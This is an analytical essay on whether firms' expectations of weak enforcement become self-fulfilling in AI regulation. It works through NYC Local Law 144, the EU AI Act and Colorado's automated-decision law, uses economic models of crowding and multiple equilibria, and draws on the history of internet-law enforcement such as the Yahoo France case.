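# Whether expectations of unenforceability become self-fulfilling in AI regulation

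## What the claim says and which steps it needs

Laws on artificial intelligence bind companies that build AI models, employers and banks that use them, and in some cases individual people. Regulators can check only a fraction of these parties. One worry is that such laws may fail because people expect them to fail. Firms and users who think that nobody will enforce a rule stop following it, and once most of them break it, a regulator with limited staff can no longer enforce it. The claim depends on whether people who expect no enforcement stop complying, whether the number of violations then exceeds what the regulator can handle, how beliefs about enforcement form, and how public agencies grow or shrink. Evidence on one of these does not settle the others.

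### A firm that doubts anyone will check

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using software to score job applicants unless an independent auditor has examined the software for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race, or how highly it scores them. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city ten business days before using the software. The duty falls on the employer even if a vendor built the software. Suppose an employer's audit costs $20,000 a year, and the manager who would have to approve the money thinks nobody from the city will ever check.

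Compliance means doing what the rule requires, whatever the motive. Here the rule requires the audit, the published summary and the notice. An employer that audits its tool because a large client insists complies as fully as one that audits because it fears a fine.

Enforcement means detecting a violation, proving it, imposing a sanction, and then collecting or carrying out that sanction. A case can fail at any of these four stages.

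- Detection. DCWP has to learn that the employer uses a scoring tool without an audit. Anyone may complain, but DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who received no notice may not know that software scored the application at all.
- Proof. The law reaches only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, so the employer can argue that its recruiters make up their own minds. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the question of whether a tool falls under the law as highly dependent on the facts.
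- Sanction. DCWP has to decide to seek a penalty, which DLA Piper puts at up to $1,500 per violation per day.
- Collection. The employer has to pay. An appeal, a settlement or a bankruptcy can reduce the sum or wipe it out.

The expected sanction is the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size. Say the manager puts the chance of detection at 10%, the chance of proof after detection at 50%, the chance that DCWP then imposes a penalty at 50%, and the chance that the city collects it at 80%. Say also that the penalty would be $150,000, the maximum daily amount for a single violation over 100 days. Then:

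0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.80 × $150,000 = 0.02 × $150,000 = $3,000

Skipping the audit saves $20,000 and costs $3,000 in expected penalties. The audit would pay for itself only if the overall chance of a collected penalty rose above about 13%. These figures are invented, apart from the $1,500 a day, and they omit other benefits and costs of an audit. A fine also brings bad publicity, and an audit may show the employer that its tool works badly. But a published summary with lopsided selection rates might help a rejected applicant sue. DCWP notes that Local Law 144 itself requires no action after a bad result, but that other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Complying may therefore cost much more than the auditor's fee.

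The manager's percentages are perceived enforcement, meaning what a firm or user believes the chance and size of a sanction to be. The true figures may differ, and the manager cannot look them up. The manager has to rely on signals, and those of late 2026 were mixed. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's alert, told clients to expect "more aggressive and sophisticated" enforcement from DCWP under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. In Colorado, which has its own law on automated decisions, the attorney general's office told businesses that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they came into compliance. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a statement does not bind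 the office later and gives firms nothing definite to plan around. The Chamber is a lobby arguing for a longer grace period, but its point about signals is fair. A careful firm and a careless one could read the same statement and estimate their risk very differently.

### The four steps

The full claim needs all of the following.

1. Firms and users who expect weak enforcement comply less.
2. Lower compliance makes enforcement less likely for each violator.
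3. Firms and users observe this and keep their low expectations, or lower them further.
4. Over time the regulator loses capacity, meaning the staff, money, skill, information, legal powers and political backing that let it enforce.

The manager's sum shows only what a manager who calculated would do, so it doesn't establish step 1, and many managers may not calculate. Firms also comply because compliance is cheap, because customers or insurers ask for it, or because their lawyers treat the law as binding without considering how likely enforcement is. The step would be wrong if similar firms with high and low estimates of the risk complied at the same rate. A survey in which non-compliers report that they expect little enforcement would not establish the step, since a firm that has already decided not to pay for an audit has good reason to adopt that belief afterwards. Better evidence would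 come from cases in which something outside the firm, such as a letter from the regulator, changed the firm's expectation and nothing else.

Step 2 is mostly arithmetic. Suppose DCWP can collect penalties in 20 cases a year. If 100 employers violate, each faces a 20% chance of a penalty, the expected sanction is $30,000, and the $20,000 audit is cheaper. If 1,000 employers violate, with the same law, penalty and agency, the chance falls to 2% and the expected sanction falls to $3,000, as in the earlier example.

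This argument depends on the number of completed cases staying at 20 as violations increase. If cases rose in proportion to violations, more violations would not make each violator safer, and the step would fail. Cases could rise because more violations may bring more complaints, or because some breaches leave traces on public websites that software can check in bulk. Fines or fees may also pay for further cases, and EU law now contains a provision of this kind. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office may reclaim from a non-compliant company the full cost of supervising and enforcing against it, including staff, for the AI systems under the Office's direct control. This would allow more cases only if the money were returned to enforcement and the Office could use it to hire the experts it needed.

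Step 3 requires firms to notice that others violate the law without consequence and to conclude that their own risk is low. Firms may fail to do either. An employer that finds no audit summary on a competitor's website cannot tell whether the competitor is breaking the law or does not use a scoring tool. Most firms also hear about enforcement secondhand, from lawyers whose alerts tend to lead with the maximum fine. It would count against this step if firms' estimates of their risk stayed high through years in which regulators sanctioned almost nobody, or if those estimates changed for reasons unrelated to what other firms did.

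Step 4 concerns institutions and takes years. An agency with few cases to show may find its budget harder to defend. Its investigators leave or never gain experience, courts never get the chance to clarify the law, and legislators may narrow a rule when they see that hardly anyone follows it. But legislators could also respond to open violation with more money and stronger powers. A record of agencies that grew after widespread non-compliance became public would refute the step. A regulator that shrank in a general round of budget cuts would not be evidence either way.

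The first three steps are enough to make a loop. Expectations lower compliance, low compliance lowers the risk, and the lower risk confirms the expectations. If step 1 is false, the loop never starts. Step 4 determines how hard it is to get out. A regulator that has kept its staff and powers might break the loop with one well-publicised campaign, but one that has lost them might not be able to mount it. Even if all four steps hold, the expectation may have made no difference, because firms may have correctly predicted that an agency could never have enforced the rule.

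### Developers, deployers and individual users

The steps do not apply equally to everyone covered by AI rules. Developers, the firms that build AI models and systems, are the easiest to find, at least at the top end, because the companies behind the best-known models are few and famous. Crowding, as in the example of the 1,000 employers, is therefore unlikely to protect them. Proving a violation is harder, because the evidence sits inside the company and takes technical skill to read. Insiders and business customers can help with that. When the EU's enforcement powers over these firms began in August 2026, the AI Office opened one confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

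Deployers are organisations or professionals that use an AI system in their own work, such as the employer above. There are far more of them, and their use of AI is often invisible from outside. How many could violate a law depends partly on its scope. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares two sets of American rules that both take effect on January 1, 2027. California's rules do not cover businesses that have less than roughly $28 million in annual revenue and fall below two other thresholds tied to personal data. Colorado's apply to organisations of every size, including nonprofits. If the attorney general's staff is small, a scope as wide as Colorado's makes step 2 more plausible.

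Individual users are the most numerous group and the one that AI statutes affect least. The EU's AI Act imposes no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, though a freelancer who uses it for work can count as a deployer. Universities, publishers and employers set most of the rules that individuals face, such as a duty to disclose AI-written text, and teachers, editors and managers enforce them. Violations of these rules are hard to detect and prove, and the penalty is seldom a fine. Individuals also complain to regulators. If they expect their complaints to achieve nothing, they may stop making them, and the regulator then loses a source of information even if no firm has changed its conduct.

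### The rules used as examples

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires disclosure of AI-generated content and chatbots. It also places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Its provisions take effect in stages, and lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. Several bodies are responsible for enforcing the Act, most prominently the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

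| What the rules cover | Who enforces them |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | The AI Office alone |
| AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
| Other AI systems, and deployers outside the provider's own group | National authorities |
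| AI systems that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

National authorities remain responsible for the exceptions, which include systems that financial institutions or police forces provide and systems for the administration of justice. Two bodies can therefore enforce the rules for one product. If a model developer sells its own chatbot to an employer, the developer answers to the AI Office and the employer answers to a national authority. Someone who has a low opinion of one body may not have a low opinion of the other.

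The EU and national levels also started from different positions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that duties for providers of new general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but that the AI Office had no power to enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Office can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though it has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". In the July 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026), lawmakers also told the Commission to give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. At national level, member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries. A firm in one of the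 other 19 could reasonably have expected little enforcement that spring.

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The law is narrow. It covers hiring and promotion tools, and the department enforces only the audit and notice requirements, while discrimination complaints go to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Researchers have been able to look for the published audits, so the law is one of the few AI rules with a measurable record of compliance.

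Colorado's law has no such record yet. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026, before it had applied, with a narrower law on automated decisions in areas like jobs, housing, credit and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), deployers must notify people that they use this technology and explain its role after an adverse decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, however, the attorney general must first give a violator 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, if a fix is possible. The expected sanction for a fixable violation is therefore close to zero until the notice arrives, however good the state is at detecting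 violations.

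## When an expectation is self-fulfilling and when it is only accurate

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) gave that name to "a false definition of the situation" that changes how people behave and comes true as a result. His example is an invented bank in 1932, the Last National Bank, which is solvent and can quickly turn a large part of its assets into cash. One day more customers than usual queue at the counters, a rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors rush to withdraw their savings. The bank fails because no bank holds enough cash to repay everybody at once. The depositors can then cite the failure as proof that they were right, though the bank would have survived for years without the rumour.

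Firms that expect no enforcement could cause a regulator to fail, and then cite the shortage of fines as proof that they were right. But a regulator that would have failed whatever they expected would leave the same record of many violations and few fines.

Even with bank runs, it is hard to tell whether an expectation was self-fulfilling or only accurate. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed statistical studies of American bank runs. In the panic of 1893, runs seem to have forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time. But Biggs found little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. The banks that failed in the 1930s already differed financially from those that survived, including in the Chicago panic of 1932, on which Merton based his bank-run story. Many of the depositors who ran may therefore have judged their banks accurately.

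### The counterfactual test

Biggs separates the two cases by asking whether the outcome would have changed if people had believed something else. For regulation, the test is whether enforcement would still have been weak if firms had not expected it to be. Weak enforcement has to mean that a violator would face little risk of a penalty, not that there are few fines, because a rule that everybody follows also produces no fines.

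| Type of belief that enforcement is weak | Enforcement if firms hold the belief | Enforcement if firms expect the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling | Weak | Strong |
| Accurate | Weak | Weak |
| Self-defeating | Strong | Weak |
| Simply mistaken | Strong | Strong |

Expectations can also be self-defeating, which Merton calls "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Suppose firms are so sure a regulator is weak that they break the rules openly, and an embarrassed legislature triples the regulator's budget. The firms' belief was true when they formed it, but acting on it made it false. If they had been more discreet, the regulator might have stayed small.

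Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. That condition fits a new regulation badly because the risk of a fine depends partly on what firms will do, so there may not yet be a true level of risk for the belief to get wrong. Biggs therefore writes of "false or arbitrary" beliefs.

Biggs also requires, as Merton did only implicitly, that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening and think their belief merely reflects the facts. British drivers keep left because other drivers do, and they know it, so Biggs classes this as a convention, not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Firms could be in either position. A compliance lawyer may understand that the regulator is swamped because everyone is violating the rules. Both situations pass the counterfactual test but call for different remedies. Better information might change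 the mind of a firm that has misread the situation, but a firm that has read it correctly needs a reason to think other firms will change too.

### A hundred firms and ten cases

Suppose complying costs each of 100 identical firms €3 million a year, and the fine for violating is €20 million. The regulator knows every violator but can finish only ten cases a year, which it picks at random. This is shared enforcement capacity, meaning that the number of cases is fixed, so each violator's risk falls as more firms violate. If ten or fewer firms violate, the regulator fines them all. If more than ten do, each violator's chance of a fine is ten divided by the number of violators.

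| Violators | Chance of a fine | Expected sanction | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | €20 million | Comply |
| 20 | 50% | €10 million | Comply |
| 50 | 20% | €4 million | Comply |
| 66 | 15.2% | €3.03 million | Comply |
| 67 | 14.9% | €2.99 million | Violate |
| 100 | 10% | €2 million | Violate |

If all 100 firms violate, each expects to lose €2 million and saves €3 million, so no firm gains by changing its conduct alone. This stable outcome is a low-compliance equilibrium, in which most firms violate because so many others do. If all 100 comply, a firm that violates alone loses €20 million for certain, so full compliance is also stable, with the same law, fine and regulatory staff.

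The tipping point is the number of violators at which the expected sanction equals the cost of complying. With *v* violators, this means 10 × €20 million ÷ *v* = €3 million, so *v* = 66.7. Violating is cheaper than complying when there are 67 or more violators, and more expensive when there are 66 or fewer. If 70 firms violate at the start, the remaining firms therefore have a reason to join them, whereas if only 60 do, the violators have a reason to stop.

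Suppose all 100 firms violate because they expect little enforcement. Their belief is correct, since each faces a risk of only 10%. Had they all expected near-certain fines, they would have complied, and any firm that then violated would almost certainly have been fined, so that belief would have been correct too. The belief in weak enforcement is therefore self-fulfilling. But a firm that complied alone would spend €3 million to avoid an expected loss of €2 million. Complying would become cheaper only if at least 34 firms switched together.

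The number of fines doesn't reliably show which situation a regulator is in. In the low-compliance equilibrium, the regulator issues ten fines a year, worth €200 million. Under full compliance it issues none, even though a violator would face ten times the risk.

More capacity can remove the low-compliance equilibrium. If all 100 firms violate and the regulator can finish *c* cases, each firm expects to lose *c*/100 × €20 million. That equals the €3 million cost of complying when *c* is 15. Above 15 cases, a firm does better to comply even if every other firm violates. Full compliance is stable even with capacity for only one case, because a lone violator would be sure of a fine. With capacity for 1 to 14 cases, both outcomes are possible, and which one occurs depends on what firms expect.

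*Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game* (Baker and Miceli, 2024) compares several ways of predicting which outcome will occur in such games. One assumes that the players end up in the outcome they like best. In the example that is universal violation, which costs each firm €2 million instead of €3 million. Another is the global games approach, which in simple cases assumes that a firm has no idea how many others will violate. If the firm treats every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely, its expected fine averages about €6.5 million, and it complies. If the regulator can handle three cases or fewer, the average drops below €3 million, and the firm violates. So a small regulator with a new rule might get compliance by default, unless something has already convinced firms that the others will ignore it. But this prediction depends on firms knowing nothing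 about what others will do, which is unlikely if they talk to the same few law firms.

### The same firms when violations are hard to find

If the regulator instead detects only one violation in ten and the other assumptions stay the same, a lone violator faces a 10% chance of a €20 million fine. Its expected loss is €2 million, which is less than the €3 million cost of complying. Violating is therefore cheaper even if the other 99 firms comply, so full compliance is no longer stable. If all 100 firms violate, the regulator detects about ten of them, and each firm's risk is still roughly 10%.

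A belief in weak enforcement is now accurate. If firms came to expect strong enforcement, they would comply until some of them tried violating and usually got away with it. Hiring more staff to finish cases would also achieve almost nothing, because the regulator can already finish nearly all the cases it detects. Full compliance would be stable only if the regulator detected more than 15% of violations, the fine exceeded €30 million, or compliance cost less than €2 million.

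Better detection does not remove the low-compliance equilibrium. Suppose the regulator detects half of all violations. A lone violator now expects to lose €10 million, so full compliance is stable. But if all 100 firms violate, the regulator detects about 50 and still finishes only ten cases, so each firm faces a 10% risk. The tipping point is back at about 67. In this example, the regulator needs detection to make full compliance possible and case-handling capacity to rule out mass violation. It can be hard to tell from outside which of the two is lacking.

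The New York employer that doubts anyone will check its hiring software is an example of poor detection. Even if the city's department had time to seek a penalty in every case it could prove, the expected sanction, using the invented figures for that employer, would be only $6,000, still far below the cost of the audit. On those figures the manager's belief is accurate, and it would stay accurate if every other employer in the city complied.

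### Crowding in the economic literature

Economists worked out this kind of feedback for crime and tax evasion long before AI rules existed. In the standard theory of deterrence, raising the expected sanction reduces crime. *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions* (Bar-Gill and Harel, 2001) examines the opposite effect, that of the crime rate on the expected sanction, and finds that it varies in both direction and size. In the 100-firm example, more violations always mean less risk per violator once the ten cases are used up, but this crowding is only one possible effect of the crime rate and has to be shown for each rule.

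Where crowding occurs, it can matter even if only one outcome is stable. In *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* (Tabarrok 1997), the chance of punishment falls as total crime rises. If one person's wages from legal work fall, for example, that person commits more crime, which slightly lowers the risk of punishment for everyone else. They then commit more crime too, and the risk falls again. With many people and one choice of parameters, the first person's final response is nearly twice the initial one. Tabarrok chose those parameters for convenience, so the doubling is an illustration, not an estimate. The model does show that a belief can be partly self-fulfilling. Firms might correctly expect weak enforcement and weaken it further by acting on that expectation.

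Bassetto and Phelan (2006), in *Tax Riots*, found the problem in a tax system designed to be as good as possible. Households have either a high or a low income, and the government sees only what they report. It taxes those who report a high income and supports those who report a low one. It can audit at most a fixed share of all households (2% in the numerical example), and an audited liar loses everything. The system is designed so that no household gains by lying if the others tell the truth. But Bassetto and Phelan proved that once the population is large enough, there is a second equilibrium, which they call a tax riot, in which every household reports a low income.

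It has two causes. Audits are spread more thinly as more households report a low income, just as with the 100 firms. The best tax plan also redistributes more when more people appear to be poor, so the reward for lying grows with the number of liars. The proof would work even if the chance of an audit stayed constant. In AI regulation, claiming that a rule does not apply may be roughly similar to reporting a low income. For example, an employer might claim that its recruiters, not its software, make the decisions. If most employers claim this, an agency can check few of them.

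Bassetto and Phelan consider three remedies. The government can give households an incentive to signal that they expect others to lie, and switch to a stricter tax plan if any household does so. This comes close to the ideal result, but households would need an unrealistic understanding of the whole system. The government can also make honesty each household's best choice whatever others do, but this robust plan allows much less support for the poor. Or it can choose the plan whose worst equilibrium is least bad, which often ends up resembling the robust plan. Preventing a riot can require little sacrifice of the ideal result if the government knows roughly what honest reports would look like. In one example with a million households, half of them poor, the stricter plan applies only if more than 50.2% report a low income. Honest reports would trigger it less than once in a million times,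 yet the threat of it rules out the riot. A regulator with a good estimate of how many employers use scoring software could in principle do something similar with claims of exemption, but no such estimate is likely to exist in the first years of a rule.

Bond and Hagerty (2009) showed in *Preventing crime waves* that adding staff to relieve crowding can make serious violations more common. In their model, offenders choose between no crime, a moderate crime and a severe one, and the authority investigates whoever looks worst.

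The following numbers are invented, but they satisfy the conditions of the result. A firm would gain €37 million from a serious violation, which carries a €20 million fine, and €18.5 million from a moderate one, which carries a €10 million fine. The regulator can finish one case for every ten firms. If all ten commit moderate violations, each has a one-in-ten chance of being fined and keeps €17.5 million on average. A firm that committed a serious violation instead would stand out, be fined for certain and keep €17 million, so it stays with the moderate violation. If the regulator doubles its capacity to one case for every five firms, the moderate violators' risk rises to one in five and they keep only €16.5 million on average. A serious violator would still keep €17 million, because it was already certain to be fined, so the serious violation is now more profitable than the moderate one.

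Bond and Hagerty prove this for cases where the regulator's information about who looks worst is accurate enough and offenders settle on the least harmful stable outcome. The same increase in staff also makes full compliance more likely among those with less to gain. Spending on better information about whom to investigate avoids the problem, at least under the same assumption about where offenders settle. The 100-firm example has only one kind of violation, so more capacity never does harm there. A regulator that concentrates on the worst offenders, as Colorado's attorney general's office says it will, is closer to Bond and Hagerty's setting.

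### How well the assumptions hold

All of these crowding results depend on enforcement capacity staying fixed while firms decide whether to comply. Bond and Hagerty defend this assumption by arguing that enforcement depends on trained people, whom an agency cannot hire quickly. Tabarrok concedes that governments spend more on fighting crime as crime rises, but argues that they do so slowly. If the regulator in the 100-firm example took two years to expand its capacity from ten cases to 16, the low-compliance equilibrium would last two years.

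The EU's AI Office illustrates both kinds of expectation. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reported that the office had 145 staff when it gained its new powers, and quoted an expert who said about 35 worked on enforcement. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that its staff was growing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be a large increase, but it would take several years, so a firm planning for next year can reasonably treat the office's capacity as fixed.

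A belief that nobody inspects can defeat itself if authorities adjust quickly. In the classic inspection game, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines, citizens choose whether to offend and authorities choose whether to inspect. Widespread crime makes inspection worthwhile, and frequent inspection makes crime unattractive, so neither universal crime nor universal compliance is stable. The game has a single equilibrium in between.

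The 100-firm example also treats unfinished cases as lost. If the law lets the regulator pursue old violations, a firm that escapes this year may still be fined later. One year's 100 violations would take ten years to clear, so the threat is weaker than an immediate fine, but it remains. But if the firms violate again every year, the backlog grows by 90 cases annually, and the regulator will never reach most of them. Firms also have to guess the regulator's capacity, and in the model in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), each missed audit makes them think a low capacity is more likely.

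The regulator in the example chooses its ten cases at random, but real regulators go after large companies, repeat offenders and firms that attract complaints, so the same crowd protects some violators better than others. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) models this with two drivers who don't pay for parking and an inspector who catches only one of them. With three parking places, a driver who parks just behind the other along the inspector's route has a one-in-three chance of a fine, while the driver in front has a two-in-three chance. A violator's protection depends on being less exposed than other violators, so a regulator that announced whom it would pursue first would deprive those firms of the crowd's protection.

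The example also assumes that firms respond only to fines, and the result depends on this. If 34 of the 100 firms comply anyway, because of their clients, their insurers or their own standards, at most 66 will violate. Each of those expects to lose at least €3.03 million and does better by complying, so the low-compliance equilibrium disappears. If the regulator can handle only two cases a year, the tipping point falls to about 13 violators, and 87 firms would have to comply for reasons other than fines to remove that equilibrium.

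### Which AI rules fit the example

The closest match is a rule that binds many deployers, is enforced by a small agency, and has violations that are easy to see but slow to prosecute. Some of the EU AI Act's transparency duties have most of these features. They took effect in August 2026, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, explains what they require. Chatbots must tell users they are dealing with a machine. Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them. A shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions and choose advertisements must put up a sign. Much of the enforcement depends on national authorities, many of which were set up late.

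These duties differ in how easily an outsider can notice a violation. Anyone can open a company's website and see whether its chatbot identifies itself. If thousands of chatbots failed to do so, a national authority could know about all of them and still pursue only a few, much as in the 100-firm example. A customer in a shop without a sign cannot tell that the cameras read faces. The shop runs little risk even if it is the only violator, and the belief that nobody will enforce the duty is probably accurate. Colorado's law binds many deployers too, but because it allows 60 days for correction, a firm that plans to wait for the attorney general's letter risks little even if every other firm complies.

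The developers of general-purpose models hardly fit the example. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the AI Office's first formal requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after the Office gained its powers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to September 1 and reports more than 30 recipients. Either way, the Office had roughly one enforcement official for each of the few dozen companies it wrote to.

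Suppose all 30 developers violated and the Office could finish only three cases a year, so that each developer faced a 10% risk of a fine. The maximum fine for a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, so its expected fine would be at most €30 million. Violating would pay only if compliance cost more than that, or if the developer expected a fine well below the maximum. Compliance could cost more than €30 million if it meant delaying a major release. Developers may also doubt that the Office can prove a violation, or that it would dare to impose a large fine on an American company. Whether those doubts are right depends little on how many other developers violate.

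## Unenforceable rules and unenforced rules: the record of internet law

An unenforced rule may still be enforceable. A belief in weak enforcement can be self-fulfilling only if the rule could be enforced. A rule may go unenforced for any of five reasons.

- Visibility. Nobody outside can see the violation. If someone copies a film from a friend's hard disk, no third party learns of it.
- Identity. The authorities see the violation but cannot tell who committed it, as with a threat sent from an anonymous e-mail account.
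- Reach. The authorities know who did it, but the violator and the violator's assets are in a country that will not help them.
- Cost. A case would take more money or staff than the authorities have, or more than the violation seems to be worth.
- Choice. Officials could bring the case and decide against it, perhaps because they prefer persuasion or fear a political row.

A rule can come close to being unenforceable only when violations are hard to see or violators are hard to identify or reach. The regulator that faced 100 firms and could finish ten cases had a cost problem, which the firms' beliefs could make worse. Beliefs have much less effect on whether anyone can see a violation or which country the violator lives in, so people who expect weak enforcement for those reasons are usually right. These obstacles can still shrink, because regulators can spend more on detection and new technology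 can identify people who were anonymous a few years earlier.

### The claim that states could not govern the internet

In the 1990s some prominent writers about the internet thought that nearly all national laws would fail there. Barlow (1996) wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in response to an American telecommunications law that punished indecent language online. Barlow, a co-founder of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He argued that governments keep order by physical force and that people have no bodies online. But he also accepted that governments would keep ruling people's bodies. This was a large concession, because a court that can fine or jail a person offline can punish what that person did online.

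Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, made a more careful legal argument. They thought efforts to control electronic information at national borders were "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in global commerce. Data could enter a country undetected, there was far too much of it for officials to handle with the resources they had, and a determined user could reconfigure a connection to appear to be somewhere else. These are problems of visibility, cost and identity, and the volume problem is close to the crowding argument. Johnson and Post also saw a problem of principle. If Minnesota could regulate a foreign gambling site because people in Minnesota could open it, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American sites on the same grounds, and every site would be subject to every country's law.

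Johnson and Post advised governments to defer to the rules that online communities made for themselves. If governments had done so, national law would have gone unenforced online by choice, and the prediction that enforcement was futile would have looked correct. According to Johnson and Post, US customs officials had already generally given up on electronic material and claimed authority only over physical goods. An expectation of unenforceability can therefore become self-fulfilling when regulators stop trying to enforce the law, even if no firm changes its conduct.

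Goldsmith replied in *Against Cyberanarchy* that online transactions still involve people in one country dealing with people in another, as telephone calls and letters do. He accepted that a state can generally enforce its law only against people who are in its territory or have assets there, people against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgments, and people it can have extradited. Extradition treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both countries. Most people who put something on the web therefore have little to fear from foreign law, which answers the worry about being subject to every country's law at once.

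Goldsmith argued that a state can still respond to a foreign website that harms its residents by acting on people and property at home. It can penalise residents who obtain the illegal material, require local internet providers to screen it, or regulate the equipment and software used to receive it. Some people will get around such measures, but "regulation need not be perfect to be effective", as long as it makes the activity burdensome enough.

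Germany had already shown how much a local presence matters. In December 1995 the Bavarian Justice Ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an online service with an office and staff in Germany, for carrying discussion groups that violated German pornography law. CompuServe blocked the groups. It could not block them only for Germans, so its customers worldwide lost access.

Goldsmith claimed only that states had the legal tools to regulate the internet, and left open how well indirect regulation would work in practice. Johnson and Post were right that a determined user could evade national controls, but Goldsmith's argument depends only on most users being less determined than that.

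### What Yahoo called impossible

French law prohibits displaying Nazi insignia in public. In April 2000 two French associations, one against racism and one of Jewish students, sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi objects for auction on its American website. In May a Paris court ordered Yahoo to make it impossible to access them from France. According to the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), issued that November, Yahoo argued that the court had no jurisdiction over a service run from the United States, that no technical means of complying existed, and that any such means would cost enough to endanger the company.

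The court appointed three experts to check the technical claim. Their main estimate was that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their IP addresses. They based this on a figure from the French association of internet providers, which told them that 20.57% of its members' connections used addresses that could not be recognised as French, and on a survey which found that 87% of people who went online from home used one of those providers. Multiplying the remaining 79% of connections by 87% gives 69%.

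The other 30% included customers of AOL, whose addresses all appeared to be in Virginia, employees on some company networks, and people who hid their address. Two of the experts, Ben Laurie and François Wallon, suggested asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. They estimated that the two methods together would filter out close to 90%. The third expert, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, doubted this because users could lie, many would see the question as an invasion of privacy, and those who deleted their cookies would have to answer it repeatedly.

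The judge also noted that Yahoo already showed French advertisements to visitors from France, so it had some way of recognising them. If the filter missed a French buyer, the delivery address would still show where the object was going. And Yahoo already refused to auction human organs, drugs and live animals. The judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay.

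Yahoo's claim of impossibility depended on how strict the order was. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006) notes that Yahoo had denied being able to comply "fully". The English translation of the order required "all necessary measures", but the associations' lawyer argued that the French text meant all reasonable or available measures. No filter in 2000 could have stopped every French user, but Yahoo could have stopped most of them.

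In early 2001 Yahoo banned auctions of items associated with hate groups from its American site. It said its reasons were unrelated to the French orders. The ban removed most of what the orders prohibited, though an American judge later found a copy of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era stamps and coins still on sale. Since the ban applied to everybody, Yahoo never had to test the experts' estimates.

France would have had trouble collecting a penalty in California. According to UNODC's *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*, an American district court ruled in 2001 that the First Amendment barred enforcement of the orders in the United States. The appeals court threw that judgment out in 2006 without settling the free-speech question. According to EDRi's *French anti-hate groups win case against Yahoo* (2006), the court thought it "extremely unlikely" that any penalty could be imposed on Yahoo's American operations.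 By then no French court had imposed a penalty. The associations had promised not to ask for one as long as Yahoo kept to its new policy, but they refused to give up the orders.

The Yahoo case refutes the claim that filtering was impossible, but it is weaker evidence that fear of a sanction changed Yahoo's conduct. Yahoo denied that the French orders caused the change, and this is hard to dismiss as a legal tactic, because blaming the orders would have strengthened its American lawsuit. But a company that admitted giving in to one country would have invited similar orders from others.

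### Enforcement through intermediaries

In their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu told the Yahoo story differently. According to *Enforcing Law Online*, Kerr's 2007 review of the book, they held that Yahoo gave in partly because France could have seized its French assets. They argued more broadly that almost everything people do online depends on intermediaries, such as internet providers, search engines and credit card companies, and that governments can regulate the intermediaries within their territory.

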